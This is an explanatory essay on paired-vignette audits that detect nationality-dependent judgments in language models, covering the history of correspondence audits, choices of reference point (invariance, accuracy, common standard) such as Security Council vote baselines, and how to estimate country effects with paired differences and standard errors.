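# Paired-vignette audits for detecting nationality-dependent judgments in language models

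## The correspondence audit and its use on language models

A paired-vignette audit tests whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, judges the same situation differently when the country in it changes. The tester writes a short scenario and makes copies, called paired vignettes, that differ only in the country named. The tester then gives each copy to the model separately and compares the answers. The audit measures the country effect, which is the average change in the model's answer when one country replaces another in the same scenarios.

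Economists and sociologists developed the correspondence audit before language models existed, to detect discrimination by people, mostly in hiring and housing. Their experiments show most clearly why the design works and what questions it leaves unanswered.

### From trained testers to written applications

Asking people whether they discriminate produces unreliable answers. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) describes the audit study as a field experiment for cases where surveys and interviews would draw socially desirable replies. Labour statistics have a different weakness, which *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) explains for American data on race: an employer sees far more of an applicant than a survey records. So when two groups with the same schooling and experience fare differently,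 the cause may be something the employer saw and the researcher did not.

One way around this is to send people. According to Oh and Yinger, scholars and community groups began paired in-person testing in housing in the 1950s. Equally qualified homeseekers from different groups look for a home, and researchers compare how sellers and landlords treat them. Researchers later did the same with job interviews, and Bertrand and Mullainathan describe the method's weaknesses. The two testers had to look the same to the employer in everything but race, so researchers matched them on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and trained them for days to interview alike. Critics thought this could never remove every difference between two people. The testers also knew what the study was for, and in one project the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination.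 A tester who expects bad treatment and does not need the job may behave in a way that provokes it. Testers were also expensive, so studies used few pairs, and one badly matched pair could largely determine a result.

In a correspondence audit, researchers send matched fictitious applications that differ in one group signal and compare the responses, so no tester has to appear in person. Some authors call this a "correspondence test" or "correspondence experiment". The encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests* credits the technique to Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, who in England in 1969 compared applicants named Robinson with applicants named Gardiner, Singh and Kaur. Most adult Indians and West Indians in Britain had themselves immigrated, so the applications also gave a primary school in the country of origin and a date of arrival. These details made the first written test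 of racial discrimination in large part a test of discrimination by national origin.

### Random names and callbacks

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known correspondence audit. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They built the résumés from real ones on job-search websites and used Massachusetts birth certificates to find the first names most distinctive of White or African-American babies. To check the names, they asked 30 people per name in public places in Chicago what race they would expect. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as African-American names, although both were distinctively African-American in the birth records. Most advertisements received four résumés,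 two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé an African-American-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name.

Résumés with White-sounding names drew a callback (a phone call or e-mail inviting the applicant to interview) 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for African-American-sounding names. At those rates, an applicant called Emily would need to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant called Lakisha about 15. Having a White-sounding name raised the callback rate by an estimated amount equal to that from eight extra years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap, since a stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding ones.

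The causal claim depends on the random assignment of names to résumés. No employer received the same résumé under two names, because identical copies would have revealed the experiment. Nobody can therefore know how an employer would have responded to a particular application under the other name. But random assignment balances résumé quality, employers' willingness to call back and the timing of applications across the two sets of names, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of applications grows. Beyond those chance differences, any gap between the two average callback rates is due to the names.

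Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé audit measures only an average difference in treatment. White applicants received more callbacks in 8.4% of the advertisements and African-American applicants in 3.5%. In the other 88%, employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody. These results can't identify which employers discriminated, because the four résumés differed and some employers will have preferred a White applicant for good reasons or by chance. The finding is also, strictly, about names. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some employers may have missed the name or not connected it with race, that many African-Americans don't have distinctively African-American names, and that the study measured callbacks rather than job offers.

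Other studies have found similar discrimination beyond those two cities. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 field studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. It also cites a later American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

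### An audit of foreign origin

In Canada, the economist Philip Oreopoulos used the design on a signal much closer to nationality. He wanted to know why immigrants admitted for their skills still struggled to find work. For *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?* (Oreopoulos, 2011), he sent 12,910 résumés to 3,225 online job postings in Toronto and Montreal in 2008 and 2009. Nearly every employer got four résumés over two or three days, with more signs of foreign origin from one to the next: an English name with a Canadian degree and Canadian experience, then a foreign name, then a foreign degree as well, then some or all of the work experience abroad.

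The wholly Canadian résumé with an English name had an estimated callback rate of about 16%. The other rates were these:

| What the résumé showed | India, Pakistan or China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign name only | 11.3% | – |
| Foreign degree, Canadian experience | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| Foreign degree, experience partly abroad | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Foreign degree, experience all abroad | 5.9% | 14.1% |

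The name alone cost more than four percentage points. A Greek name on an otherwise Canadian résumé cost four, although its bearer was very probably born in Canada and spoke English from childhood. Years of work in India, Pakistan or China cost still more, while none of the British rates differs from the Canadian one by a statistically significant amount. Employers do not seem to have marked down foreign experience as such; it mattered which country it came from. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the British résumés also carried English names.)

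The experiment establishes that the country on the résumé changed the outcome, but not how much of the change came from dislike and how much from guesses about the applicant's English. Recruiters justified the results to Oreopoulos by citing concerns about language skills. Yet the gap did not shrink when the résumé listed fluency in several languages, a job at a multinational firm or a degree from a highly selective university. He concluded that recruiters do not fully account for such offsetting facts.

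### A language model in the employer's place

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the design to language models. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White) and two genders. They changed the applicant's name, title and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a historically Black college or a mention of a husband. The model received the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It then summarized the applicant's strengths and weaknesses and gave scores from 1 to 5, the last for whether the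 district should hire the person.

To validate the comparison, the researchers checked whether the models could identify the applicant's intended race and gender from the altered dossiers. They asked the models for only those two attributes, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

Across the eight models, the female versions scored moderately higher than the male ones. The Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than the White ones, the reverse of the result in Boston and Chicago, though the gaps were smaller in the models of the French company Mistral. The pattern persisted in one of the eight, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions, left out the interview, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job from the racially diverse Texas district to a mostly White one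 in West Virginia.

In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect that the gaps stem from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try, among other things, to correct biases, but they did not test this. In the supplemental material, which covers eleven models, they translate the scores into hypothetical hires and find differences of only a few percentage points, widest when only the top score counts as a hire.

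Newer audits show why one should not generalise much from this result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, with a Black-sounding name on one profile and a White-sounding name on the other, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone screen. The oldest model, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Nine of the thirteen newer models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two did so only weakly, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 had leaned towards minority applicants in the Texas dossiers, but it leaned towards White names here. The two tests used different jobs and answer formats, and possibly different versions of the model, so neither finding refutes the other. Each result describes a model doing a particular task, and GPT-3.5 probably has no single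 bias that holds across tasks.

The same goes for gender. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries, and the male version of a résumé came out ahead on average with every model, by roughly 1 to 3%, where the Texas ratings had favoured women. (Their male and female versions also differed in some descriptive wording, which explains part of the gap.)

### What a model makes easier, and what goes missing

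Oreopoulos sent each employer four résumés within days, so he had to vary the layout, cover letter, e-mail address and even the file name to make them look like the work of four people. A language model queried in a fresh session has no access to earlier queries. The auditor can therefore show it every version of a dossier, changing only the signal, and compare the answers dossier by dossier. This removes the other differences between résumés, which the newspaper experiment had to rely on chance to even out.

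Audits of language models can also be much larger. Bertrand and Mullainathan were limited mainly by the number of new job openings each week, and they sent just under 5,000 résumés over most of a year. Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 résumés into 29,808 versions and planned 1,490,400 requests to their five models. An auditor can also send a model the same prompt repeatedly to measure how much its answer varies, which no employer would tolerate. In trial runs, Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of a single applicant varied by around half a point on the five-point scale. With 801 dossiers, they could still expect to detect an average difference of a tenth of a point.

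When a language model is audited this way, there is no real vacancy. An employer who phones an applicant is about to commit time to that person and perhaps pay them a salary, whereas a score of 4 in a test has no consequences. As far as the researchers knew, the Texas district used no algorithm to evaluate its applicants, and the prompt was their own guess at how an employer might use one. Commercial screening software does exist, and Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. Auditing a model on its own, with a prompt the researchers wrote, does not test such a product.

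The large number of answers in a language model audit can also mislead. A million answers from five models are evidence only about those five, in the versions the auditor used, whereas answers to 1,300 job advertisements come from a great many employers and are evidence about something like a labour market.

A swap tests only the signal that the auditor changes. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before it scores anyone. It would pass a name-swapping audit perfectly, but race and gender could still affect the score through the rest of the dossier. In their own dossiers, a simple statistical model could predict an applicant's race and gender almost as well after the obvious markers were removed as before.

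### Where the country stands in the prompt

Audits for nationality replace the name on the résumé with a country signal, which is anything that indicates the country, such as the label "Norwegian", a personal name, a city, or the name of a leader. A country can occupy four different places in a prompt, a complication that does not arise with race and gender in a job application because they belong to the applicant.

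The country that differs between paired vignettes can be the nationality of a person the model judges, like the origin of the applicants in Toronto. In a 2023 study listed by Keita and colleagues, Salinas and colleagues stated nationality outright and asked models for job recommendations and salaries. The country can also be the state whose act the model judges, as when someone asks whether a government was right to close its border. It can be the setting of events without being judged itself; replacing the Texas school district with one in West Virginia was a change of setting between US states. Or it can be the user's own country, as when someone mentions living in Kenya and then asks about something else.

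An invented example, which comes from no study, shows what a paired vignette about a state looks like:

> Border police of [COUNTRY] hold a foreign journalist for 48 hours without giving a reason. How justified is this, from 1 to 7?

A higher number means more justified. The auditor fills the bracket with Norway and then Egypt to make a pair, or with thirty countries in turn to make a set. Like any such test, this one has three validity problems: the country's name conveys information besides nationality, the model may notice the comparison, and a rating on a seven-point scale may not predict what the model does in actual use.

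The country in the example is both the state whose act is being judged and the setting, since a country's border police normally work at its own border. To separate the two, an auditor would have to write about, say, officers on a joint mission abroad. Small changes to the wording give the country a different role. With "A [NATIONALITY] journalist refuses to answer the border police. How justified is this?", the model judges a person's act instead. If the police are always Peruvian and the prompt starts with "I live in [COUNTRY]", only the user's country varies.

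Pooling the answers to these similar versions into one figure for bias by country would mix judgments that call for different standards. For judgments about people, employment law and all the experiments above rest on the norm that applicants with the same qualifications should get the same treatment, whatever their origin, so a gap counts against the judge. States, however, differ in their courts, press laws and records of earlier detentions, so someone with no prejudice might interpret an unexplained 48-hour detention differently depending on the border.

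## What equal treatment of countries would look like

Suppose a model rates the 48-hour detention as less justified in Egypt than in Norway. Whether this gap is bias depends on the reference point, the pattern of answers that the auditor treats as unbiased. An auditor can choose among three reference points. Invariance requires the same answer whichever country the prompt names. Accuracy requires answers that match each country's actual record. A common standard requires answers that agree with a rule or a human judgment that applies to every country alike.

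### Invariance

Invariance fits judgments about people best, since employment law already rests on it and does not accept a true generalisation about a group as a defence. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts less schooling for people from developing countries than for people from developed ones. Even if statistics support the prediction, the model falls short of the ideal of equal treatment.

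Invariance is also the right standard when the text gives enough information to settle the answer, even if the text is about a state. If a vignette says that soldiers shot prisoners who had surrendered, and asks whether this was a war crime, naming a different army should not change the answer.

The main objection is that most vignettes about states omit a lot of information, and the country's name supplies some of it. For example, the right answer to whether last week's election was probably fair depends on where it took place. A model that gave the same answer for every country would fail to use relevant information about those countries.

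A model can also easily satisfy invariance without being fair or useful, for instance by refusing every request. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models analysed identical conflicts with the countries swapped. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for uneven treatment of countries in conflict or tension, partly because it often refused both versions.

### Accuracy

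Choi and colleagues prefer accuracy to equal treatment as the standard for states. They argue that research on demographic bias mostly measures models against an ideal world, because it takes as a moral axiom that individuals deserve equal treatment whatever their group. They think this axiom applies less strongly to states. States pursue their own interests, and some behave more selfishly than others on a given issue, so portraying them all as identical would make a model unrealistic and less useful for diplomatic analysis. They therefore define nation-level bias as the discrepancy between a country's actual characteristics and the model's perception of them, so each country has its own unbiased status.

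This argument is convincing for questions of fact. How China voted on a draft resolution is a matter of record, so a model can be wrong about it. The argument is much weaker for questions of blame, because there is no record of how irresponsible a country is. Someone has to decide which acts count and how heavily. Accuracy about a state also doesn't justify judgments about its citizens, since an Eritrean job applicant is not responsible for Eritrea's press laws.

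The problem of blame had already arisen in an earlier test suite, *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which used UN Security Council records from 2013 to 2024, covering 515 adopted resolutions and 66 failed drafts. In one of its three tests, the model voted as the representative of a given country, and the researchers compared its votes with the country's real ones. The other two tests asked which of two countries was more irresponsible, and how strongly each country was associated with various keywords. For these two, the researchers acknowledged that they had no unbiased answer to compare with, since experts disagree about which countries are bad actors, so they treated a strong and consistent skew as bias. But an accurate model would produce the same skew if one country really had behaved worse than the others.

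### Five tests built on Security Council votes

The October 2026 suite by Choi, Choi and Jang is meant to supply the missing reference points. It extends the collection to 722 records, each with a resolution's text, the votes and the meeting minutes. It covers the five permanent members of the Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which can each veto a resolution and are the only states with a continuous voting record.

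| Test | What the model does | What counts as unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Which is worse | Picks the more irresponsible or uncooperative of two members, for each of eight Council functions | A ranking computed from votes |
| Keywords | Ranks the members by contribution, and as worst actor, on keywords in seven topic categories | A ranking computed from votes |
| Vote simulation | Votes on the 66 failed drafts as a given member | The member's real votes |
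| False veto | Names the likely vetoer of a resolution that in fact passed | Never being named |
| Headlines | Writes ten neutral headlines for each failed draft | Headlines equally close to supportive and hostile ones about the member |

To compute the two rankings, Choi and colleagues score each vote on a failed draft as 0.5 if it is in favour, 0 if it is an abstention and −1 if it is against. They then adjust the score using *s*, the share of the drafts on that function or topic that the country helped to write. A vote in favour counts for 0.5 × (1 − *s*), because support for one's own proposal is partly self-interested. A vote against counts for −1 × *s*, because Choi and colleagues treat opposition as a stronger signal when the country is active in the area. A small minimum keeps either multiplier from falling to zero. They multiply each adjusted score by the draft's relevance to the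 function or topic and add up the results.

They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral Small and Qwen3-30B (with reasoning mode off). All four were small or old by October 2026. That matters because the reasoning models in the 2025 suite, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally predicted countries' votes better than the non-reasoning models.

In the "which is worse" test, all four models put China in a worse position than the baseline did for six of the eight functions, and the United Kingdom in a better one for six or seven. The keyword test gave a similar result for China, which fell below its baseline in all seven categories with three models and in six with the fourth. The United States rose above its baseline just as consistently. The other three tests gave these ranges across the four models:

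| Country | Simulated votes (above 0 = more supportive than the real votes) | Times named as vetoer | Headline score (above 0 = closer to supportive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 to +9.2 | 11 to 119 | −0.035 to +0.006 |
| France | +13.5 to +19.0 | 8 to 16 | +0.021 to +0.039 |
| Russia | −30.0 to +1.8 | 240 to 584 | −0.037 to −0.018 |
| United Kingdom | +13.2 to +21.3 | 0 to 2 | about 0 to +0.022 |
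| United States | +16.0 to +24.5 | 22 to 394 | about 0 to +0.019 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards opposition for China and Russia and towards support for the three Western members. But both scores of −30 come from GPT-4o-mini, and the other three models overstated China's support. GPT-4o-mini also named the United States as the vetoer more often than it named Russia. The main differences are all small.

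Choi and colleagues also ran the vote simulation and the headline test for ten elected members, including Japan, Brazil and Ghana. The simulated votes were slightly more supportive than the real ones in 38 of 40 combinations of country and model, with no East–West split. However, these countries had together cast only six votes against a draft, which the researchers note limits the test's power to detect a bias towards opposition.

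### Is a voting record a neutral baseline?

The rankings depend heavily on how the researchers score a vote. In an invented example, one country helped write 40% of the drafts on some function and another helped write 5%. The first country loses 0.4 points for a vote against, and the second loses 0.05 (or the minimum deduction, if that is higher). For a vote in favour, the first gains 0.3 points and the second gains 0.475. With a deduction of 0.05, the country that rarely drafts could oppose nine resolutions for every one it supported and still finish above zero.

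The real votes on the 66 failed drafts, which the 2025 paper lists, show how much this matters. China voted against 12, France 15, the United Kingdom 16, the United States 27 and Russia 32. By that count China has the best record. If each vote in favour scores 0.5 and each vote against scores −1, with no adjustment for drafting, France comes first with 5 points and China second with 4.5. Russia is last and the United States fourth under both methods. So the bottom of the ranking is fairly robust, but China's first place is not, and the finding of bias against China depends on it. A language model also chose which functions and topics each draft was relevant to, so the baseline for judging models includes a model's judgments.

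A ranking also limits the possible results. In the baseline, China ranks first in six of the seven topic categories, where a model can only match that position or place China lower. Russia ranks last in five of the eight functions, where a model can only match that position or place Russia higher. For all four models, Russia's position matched the baseline in five functions and was worse in three. Those counts imply that every model singled out Russia most often in at least seven of the eight functions. Choi and colleagues call the bias against Russia mild and the bias against China pronounced. If the standard were invariance, meaning that a model should pick all five members equally often, Russia would be the main target.

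A voting record also doesn't show why a government voted as it did. A veto cast to shield an ally looks the same in the record as one cast because the text is bad. A country's record would also differ from one body to another. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' votes with those of national delegations on 5,602 roll calls in the UN General Assembly between 1946 and 2012. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and a ranking of cooperative states based on those votes would cover different questions in different decades.

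The vote simulation has a much better reference point, because simulated votes can be compared with each country's recorded votes, but its total scores still need careful interpretation. A model that voted in favour of every draft, whatever the country, would score +33 for Russia, +30 for the United States, +24 for the United Kingdom, +22.5 for China and +20.5 for France. High scores for the Western members could therefore come largely from a habit of voting yes. The evidence for different treatment is that the same models showed less of this habit when voting as China or Russia. A score near zero does not prove accuracy either, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Mistral Small scored only −4.8 for Russia, but in the 2025 suite the Mistral model playing Russia abstained on about 38 of the 66 drafts, while Russia itself had abstained on two.

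The false-veto test departs from the researchers' own definition of bias. The model has to name one of the five countries, so the five cannot all meet a baseline of never being named. If told that somebody vetoed the resolution, an accurate guesser would name Russia fairly often, because Russia cast 31% of the five members' votes against the failed drafts, compared with 16% for the United Kingdom. Mistral Small named Russia for roughly nine resolutions in ten, and no model named the United Kingdom more than twice on average. The models seem to exaggerate the voting record, but by less than a baseline of zero suggests.

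### A common standard

Abboud and colleagues worked with postdoctoral researchers in international law to write 61 scenarios of genocide, aggression, war crimes and other violations, each with one country as the aggressor and another as the target. They then swapped the two countries and left everything else unchanged, including the year and the invented place names. The model had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, and defend each side.

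One advantage of a common standard is that it applies the same rule to every state without assuming that states are alike. The rule can still give different answers when the relevant facts differ. For example, whether a state has broken a treaty depends on whether it ever joined. But somebody has to choose the standard. Lawyers disagree about hard cases, and critics have long complained that international criminal law is enforced selectively. A panel of human raters does not avoid the problem, since it may share the prejudice the audit is meant to detect. Choi and colleagues decided against using diplomatic experts because their assessments of countries differ widely.

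A model can also apply a standard consistently but incorrectly. *Poli-Bias* uses another language model to score how much the two answers in a pair differ, so a model that wrongly cleared both aggressors in the same words would get a perfect score. The scores therefore measure invariance, which the law gives good reason to expect here. An auditor would need an answer key to check whether the model also got the law right.

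Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues included pairs of fictional countries and pairs without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany, as comparisons. All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the comparison pairs. The researchers accept that this may partly reflect assumptions a model makes from a real country's name, such as how plausible the scenario is, and not only a double standard.

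### Advice to a user who names a country

When the country is the user's own, the user may want the answer to change. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dilemmas included an arranged marriage, a job abroad for an eldest child with ageing parents, and a disagreement with a manager. The prompts covered ten countries and were in English or the local language, and some contained a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

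The models adapted too much to the named country under invariance and too little under accuracy. English prompts that named no country, the American baseline, averaged 4.23. English prompts that named one of the other nine countries averaged 3.71, with 3.05 for India and 4.40 for Germany. Jeripity Venkata also compared the scores with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and found the advice 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values on average. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and only Japan's was negative, at −0.43.

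Some adaptation is surely useful. In one of the dilemmas, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. Her country affects which divorce laws apply to her and how her relatives may react, so good advice would consider both. But she has already said that she wants to keep her career, and giving her wishes less weight because of the average opinion in her country would be stereotyping. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit does not measure what users from these countries want. Asking them to rate the advice would provide a human standard that neither invariance nor survey averages can replace.

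The survey comparison also has a serious error. The audit matches each dilemma to a survey question, but the questionnaire of the World Values Survey shows that four of the five questions are not what the audit takes them to be:

| Question | What the audit takes it to measure | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Greater respect for authority |
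| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

Only the question on the importance of religion is labelled correctly, and eight of the ten dilemmas depend on mislabelled questions. The survey has a question on divorce, but the World Values Survey (2024) lists it as Q185. Because of the mislabelling, the audit compares advice on a wife's career with how much confidence respondents in her country have in universities. It also compares advice about challenging a manager with a score based on respondents' confidence in their government, which gives China 1.00, the most collectivist value possible.

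Japan's exception is also doubtful because its value is 5.00, the top of the scale, for the two marriage dilemmas and the two that rely on religion, so no advice on those four could count as too individualist. Neither the average gap of 0.76 nor the reversal for Japan can be taken as a measure of how far the advice departs from local values.

The effect of naming a country does not depend on the survey, so this error does not apply to it. But the models that scored the responses were given the user's country, and their own associations with India or Germany may account for part of the difference.

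### The detained journalist under each reference point

Suppose the auditor fills in Norway and Eritrea in the border-police vignette, which is rated from 1 to 7. According to ReliefWeb (2026), these countries rank first and last in the 2026 World Press Freedom Index, compiled by Reporters Without Borders. If equal treatment means accuracy, the auditor uses the index as the record and expects a higher rating for Norway, whose police are more likely to have had a lawful reason that the vignette leaves out. If it means applying a common standard, the auditor adopts the rule that police must tell people why they are detaining them, and expects a rating of 1 or 2 for either country when police break that rule.

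| Norway | Eritrea | Invariance | Accuracy | Common standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 2 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | 6 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A model that answers 4 and 2 is biased by the invariance standard but well informed by the accuracy standard. Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the question "how justified is this". If it refers only to the act as described, the ratings should match, because the police gave no reason in either country. If it also asks for a guess about the reason for the detention, the country's record is relevant. An auditor can remove some of this ambiguity by asking, for example, whether the police broke the rule on giving reasons.

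Accuracy also doesn't determine how far apart two countries' ratings should be. The index puts Norway above Eritrea, but its scores don't convert to points on a seven-point scale, so ratings of 7 and 1 would pass as easily as 4 and 2. To catch a model that exaggerates a real difference, the auditor needs data for estimating the size of the gap, such as the share of detentions in each country that courts later found unlawful.

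If the vignette instead gives the journalist's nationality and asks whether she was right to refuse to answer the police, the index is no longer a suitable reference point, because it ranks states and not reporters. Invariance is then the natural starting point, though an Eritrean exile might have reasons for silence that a Norwegian would not. In either version, the auditor has to choose the reference point before looking at the answers. Otherwise, an auditor who saw ratings like 4 and 2 could choose the reference point that gave the preferred verdict.

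## From paired answers to an estimated country effect

After choosing a reference point, the auditor estimates the country effect from the model's answers, with a margin of error. The calculation is the same for all three reference points, and only the target value differs. The target is zero under invariance but need not be zero under accuracy or a common standard.

### One difference per scenario

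The auditor writes many scenarios that call for the same sort of judgment, such as 40 police actions to rate from 1 to 7, and makes a version of each for country A and country B. The model answers every version several times, always in a fresh session. For each scenario, the auditor averages the runs for A, averages the runs for B, and subtracts the second average from the first. This gives one difference, *d*, per scenario. With *n* scenarios, the estimated country effect is

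> mean difference = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

The standard error indicates how far this estimate would typically fall from the true effect if the auditor repeated the audit with other scenarios of the same sort:

> standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from scenario to scenario. To calculate it, the auditor squares each difference's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by *n* − 1 and takes the square root. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this paired method for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two countries with one model.

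In an invented example, 40 scenarios are each run 10 times per country, and the differences between countries across scenarios have a mean of 0.30 points and a standard deviation of 0.90. The standard error is 0.90 / √40, or 0.14. The 95% interval is about two standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.01 to 0.59. The model probably rates country A's police more favourably, but the effect could be anything from negligible to more than half a point.

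Subtracting within scenarios prevents a mistake that Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found in their own work, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They had five models rate job applications under names signalling different races. In the main test, every application appeared equally often with each group's names, but a side test of reworded instructions used fewer combinations, and a quirk in the assignment gave the Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. In the raw averages, one rewording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

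Missing answers can cause the same imbalance. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university, and 251 of the 248,400 responses were in the wrong format. In one model's run, the failures were concentrated among certain founders, so discarding them would have biased the estimate. Facchini recovered them all with a fixed rule. Auditors comparing countries should likewise count refusals and unreadable answers separately for each country before leaving any out.

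### Repeated runs are not extra scenarios

Suppose the example's answers to an identical prompt have a standard deviation of 1.0 from run to run. With 10 runs averaged for each country, this variation contributes a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.20 to each scenario's difference. The total variance of the differences across scenarios is 0.90², or 0.81. The remaining 0.61 arises because the country matters more in some scenarios than in others, and more runs cannot remove it.

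| Scenarios | Runs per country | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 10 | 800 | 0.14 |
| 40 | unlimited | – | 0.12 |
| 80 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 0.08 |

An auditor who treats the 400 pairs of runs as independent observations will calculate a standard error of 0.08 and an interval of 0.14 to 0.46, which make the effect look much more certain than it is. That standard error would be correct for 400 different scenarios with one pair of runs each, but the audit has only 40 scenarios.

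Facchini's data show how much the unit of analysis can matter. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with White American names. A year later, the gap had disappeared. Each round had 5,400 requests but only 36 founder names, six of them French. The change had a p-value (the probability of a change at least that large if nothing had really changed) below 0.001 when requests were counted as independent, after correction for the nine effects tested. The corrected p-value was 0.131 when names were the unit, which is weak evidence of a change. An audit that uses personal names to signal country therefore needs many names per country as well as many scenarios.

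Paraphrases don't count as new scenarios either. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions on each of two topics and six paraphrases of each question. He treated each topic as having 30 independent units, not 180, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a standard error three times too small.

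Published results differ on how many times it is worth running each scenario. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, differences between scenarios were the largest source of variation in individual scores, and that using more distinct scenarios always made the average more precise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found something similar on a multiple-choice exam. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget mainly on new questions and then on new wordings. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons of models, run-to-run noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions.

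The worked example shows that these findings are compatible. With one run per country, run-to-run noise makes up 2.0 of a total variance of 2.61, so the first few repeats help a great deal. With ten runs, it makes up only 0.20 of 0.81, and adding scenarios helps more than adding runs. An auditor can use a small pilot to find when new scenarios become more useful than repeats for a given model and set of scenarios.

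Wang also points out that only run-to-run noise matters to someone who cares about one specific set of questions. For the 40 police actions alone, the standard error would be 0.07 and the interval 0.16 to 0.44. That result would be valid for those 40 vignettes, but most auditors want to draw a conclusion about a type of judgment, which requires the wider interval.

### When pairing helps

The alternative to pairing is to use 40 scenarios for country A and a different 40 for country B. Miller's formulas show what pairing gains:

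> variance of the paired estimate = (variance for A + variance for B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / *n*

The covariance is high when the scenarios that get high ratings with country A also get high ratings with country B. If the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated effect by a share equal to the correlation between the two sets of answers. (Miller puts the saving at a third in an example with a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half.) Suppose the scenario averages in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1.5 for each country. The correlation is then 0.82, and the standard error is 0.34 without pairing instead of 0.14, so the unpaired design would probably have missed an effect of 0.30.

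Pairing helps little when the answers to the two versions barely correlate. This can happen if each version is run only once and the answers are noisy, or if all the scenarios are about equally serious, which leaves few differences between them to remove. Translation also weakens the correlation. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) scored ten models on how strongly they preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Items' scores in English correlated at 0.48 with their scores after rewording in English, but at only 0.23 with their scores after translation. An audit that poses the Norwegian scenario in Norwegian and the Egyptian one in Arabic would therefore benefit less from pairing than one entirely in English.

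Matching can also reveal the experiment, as it could with human employers, if the auditor shows both versions in one prompt. The model may then treat them equally, and such ties provide no estimate of bias. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide money among appeals for aid that differed only in the names, and the models overwhelmingly split it equally. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave equal ranks within every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the names signalled different races or the applicants had different hobbies.

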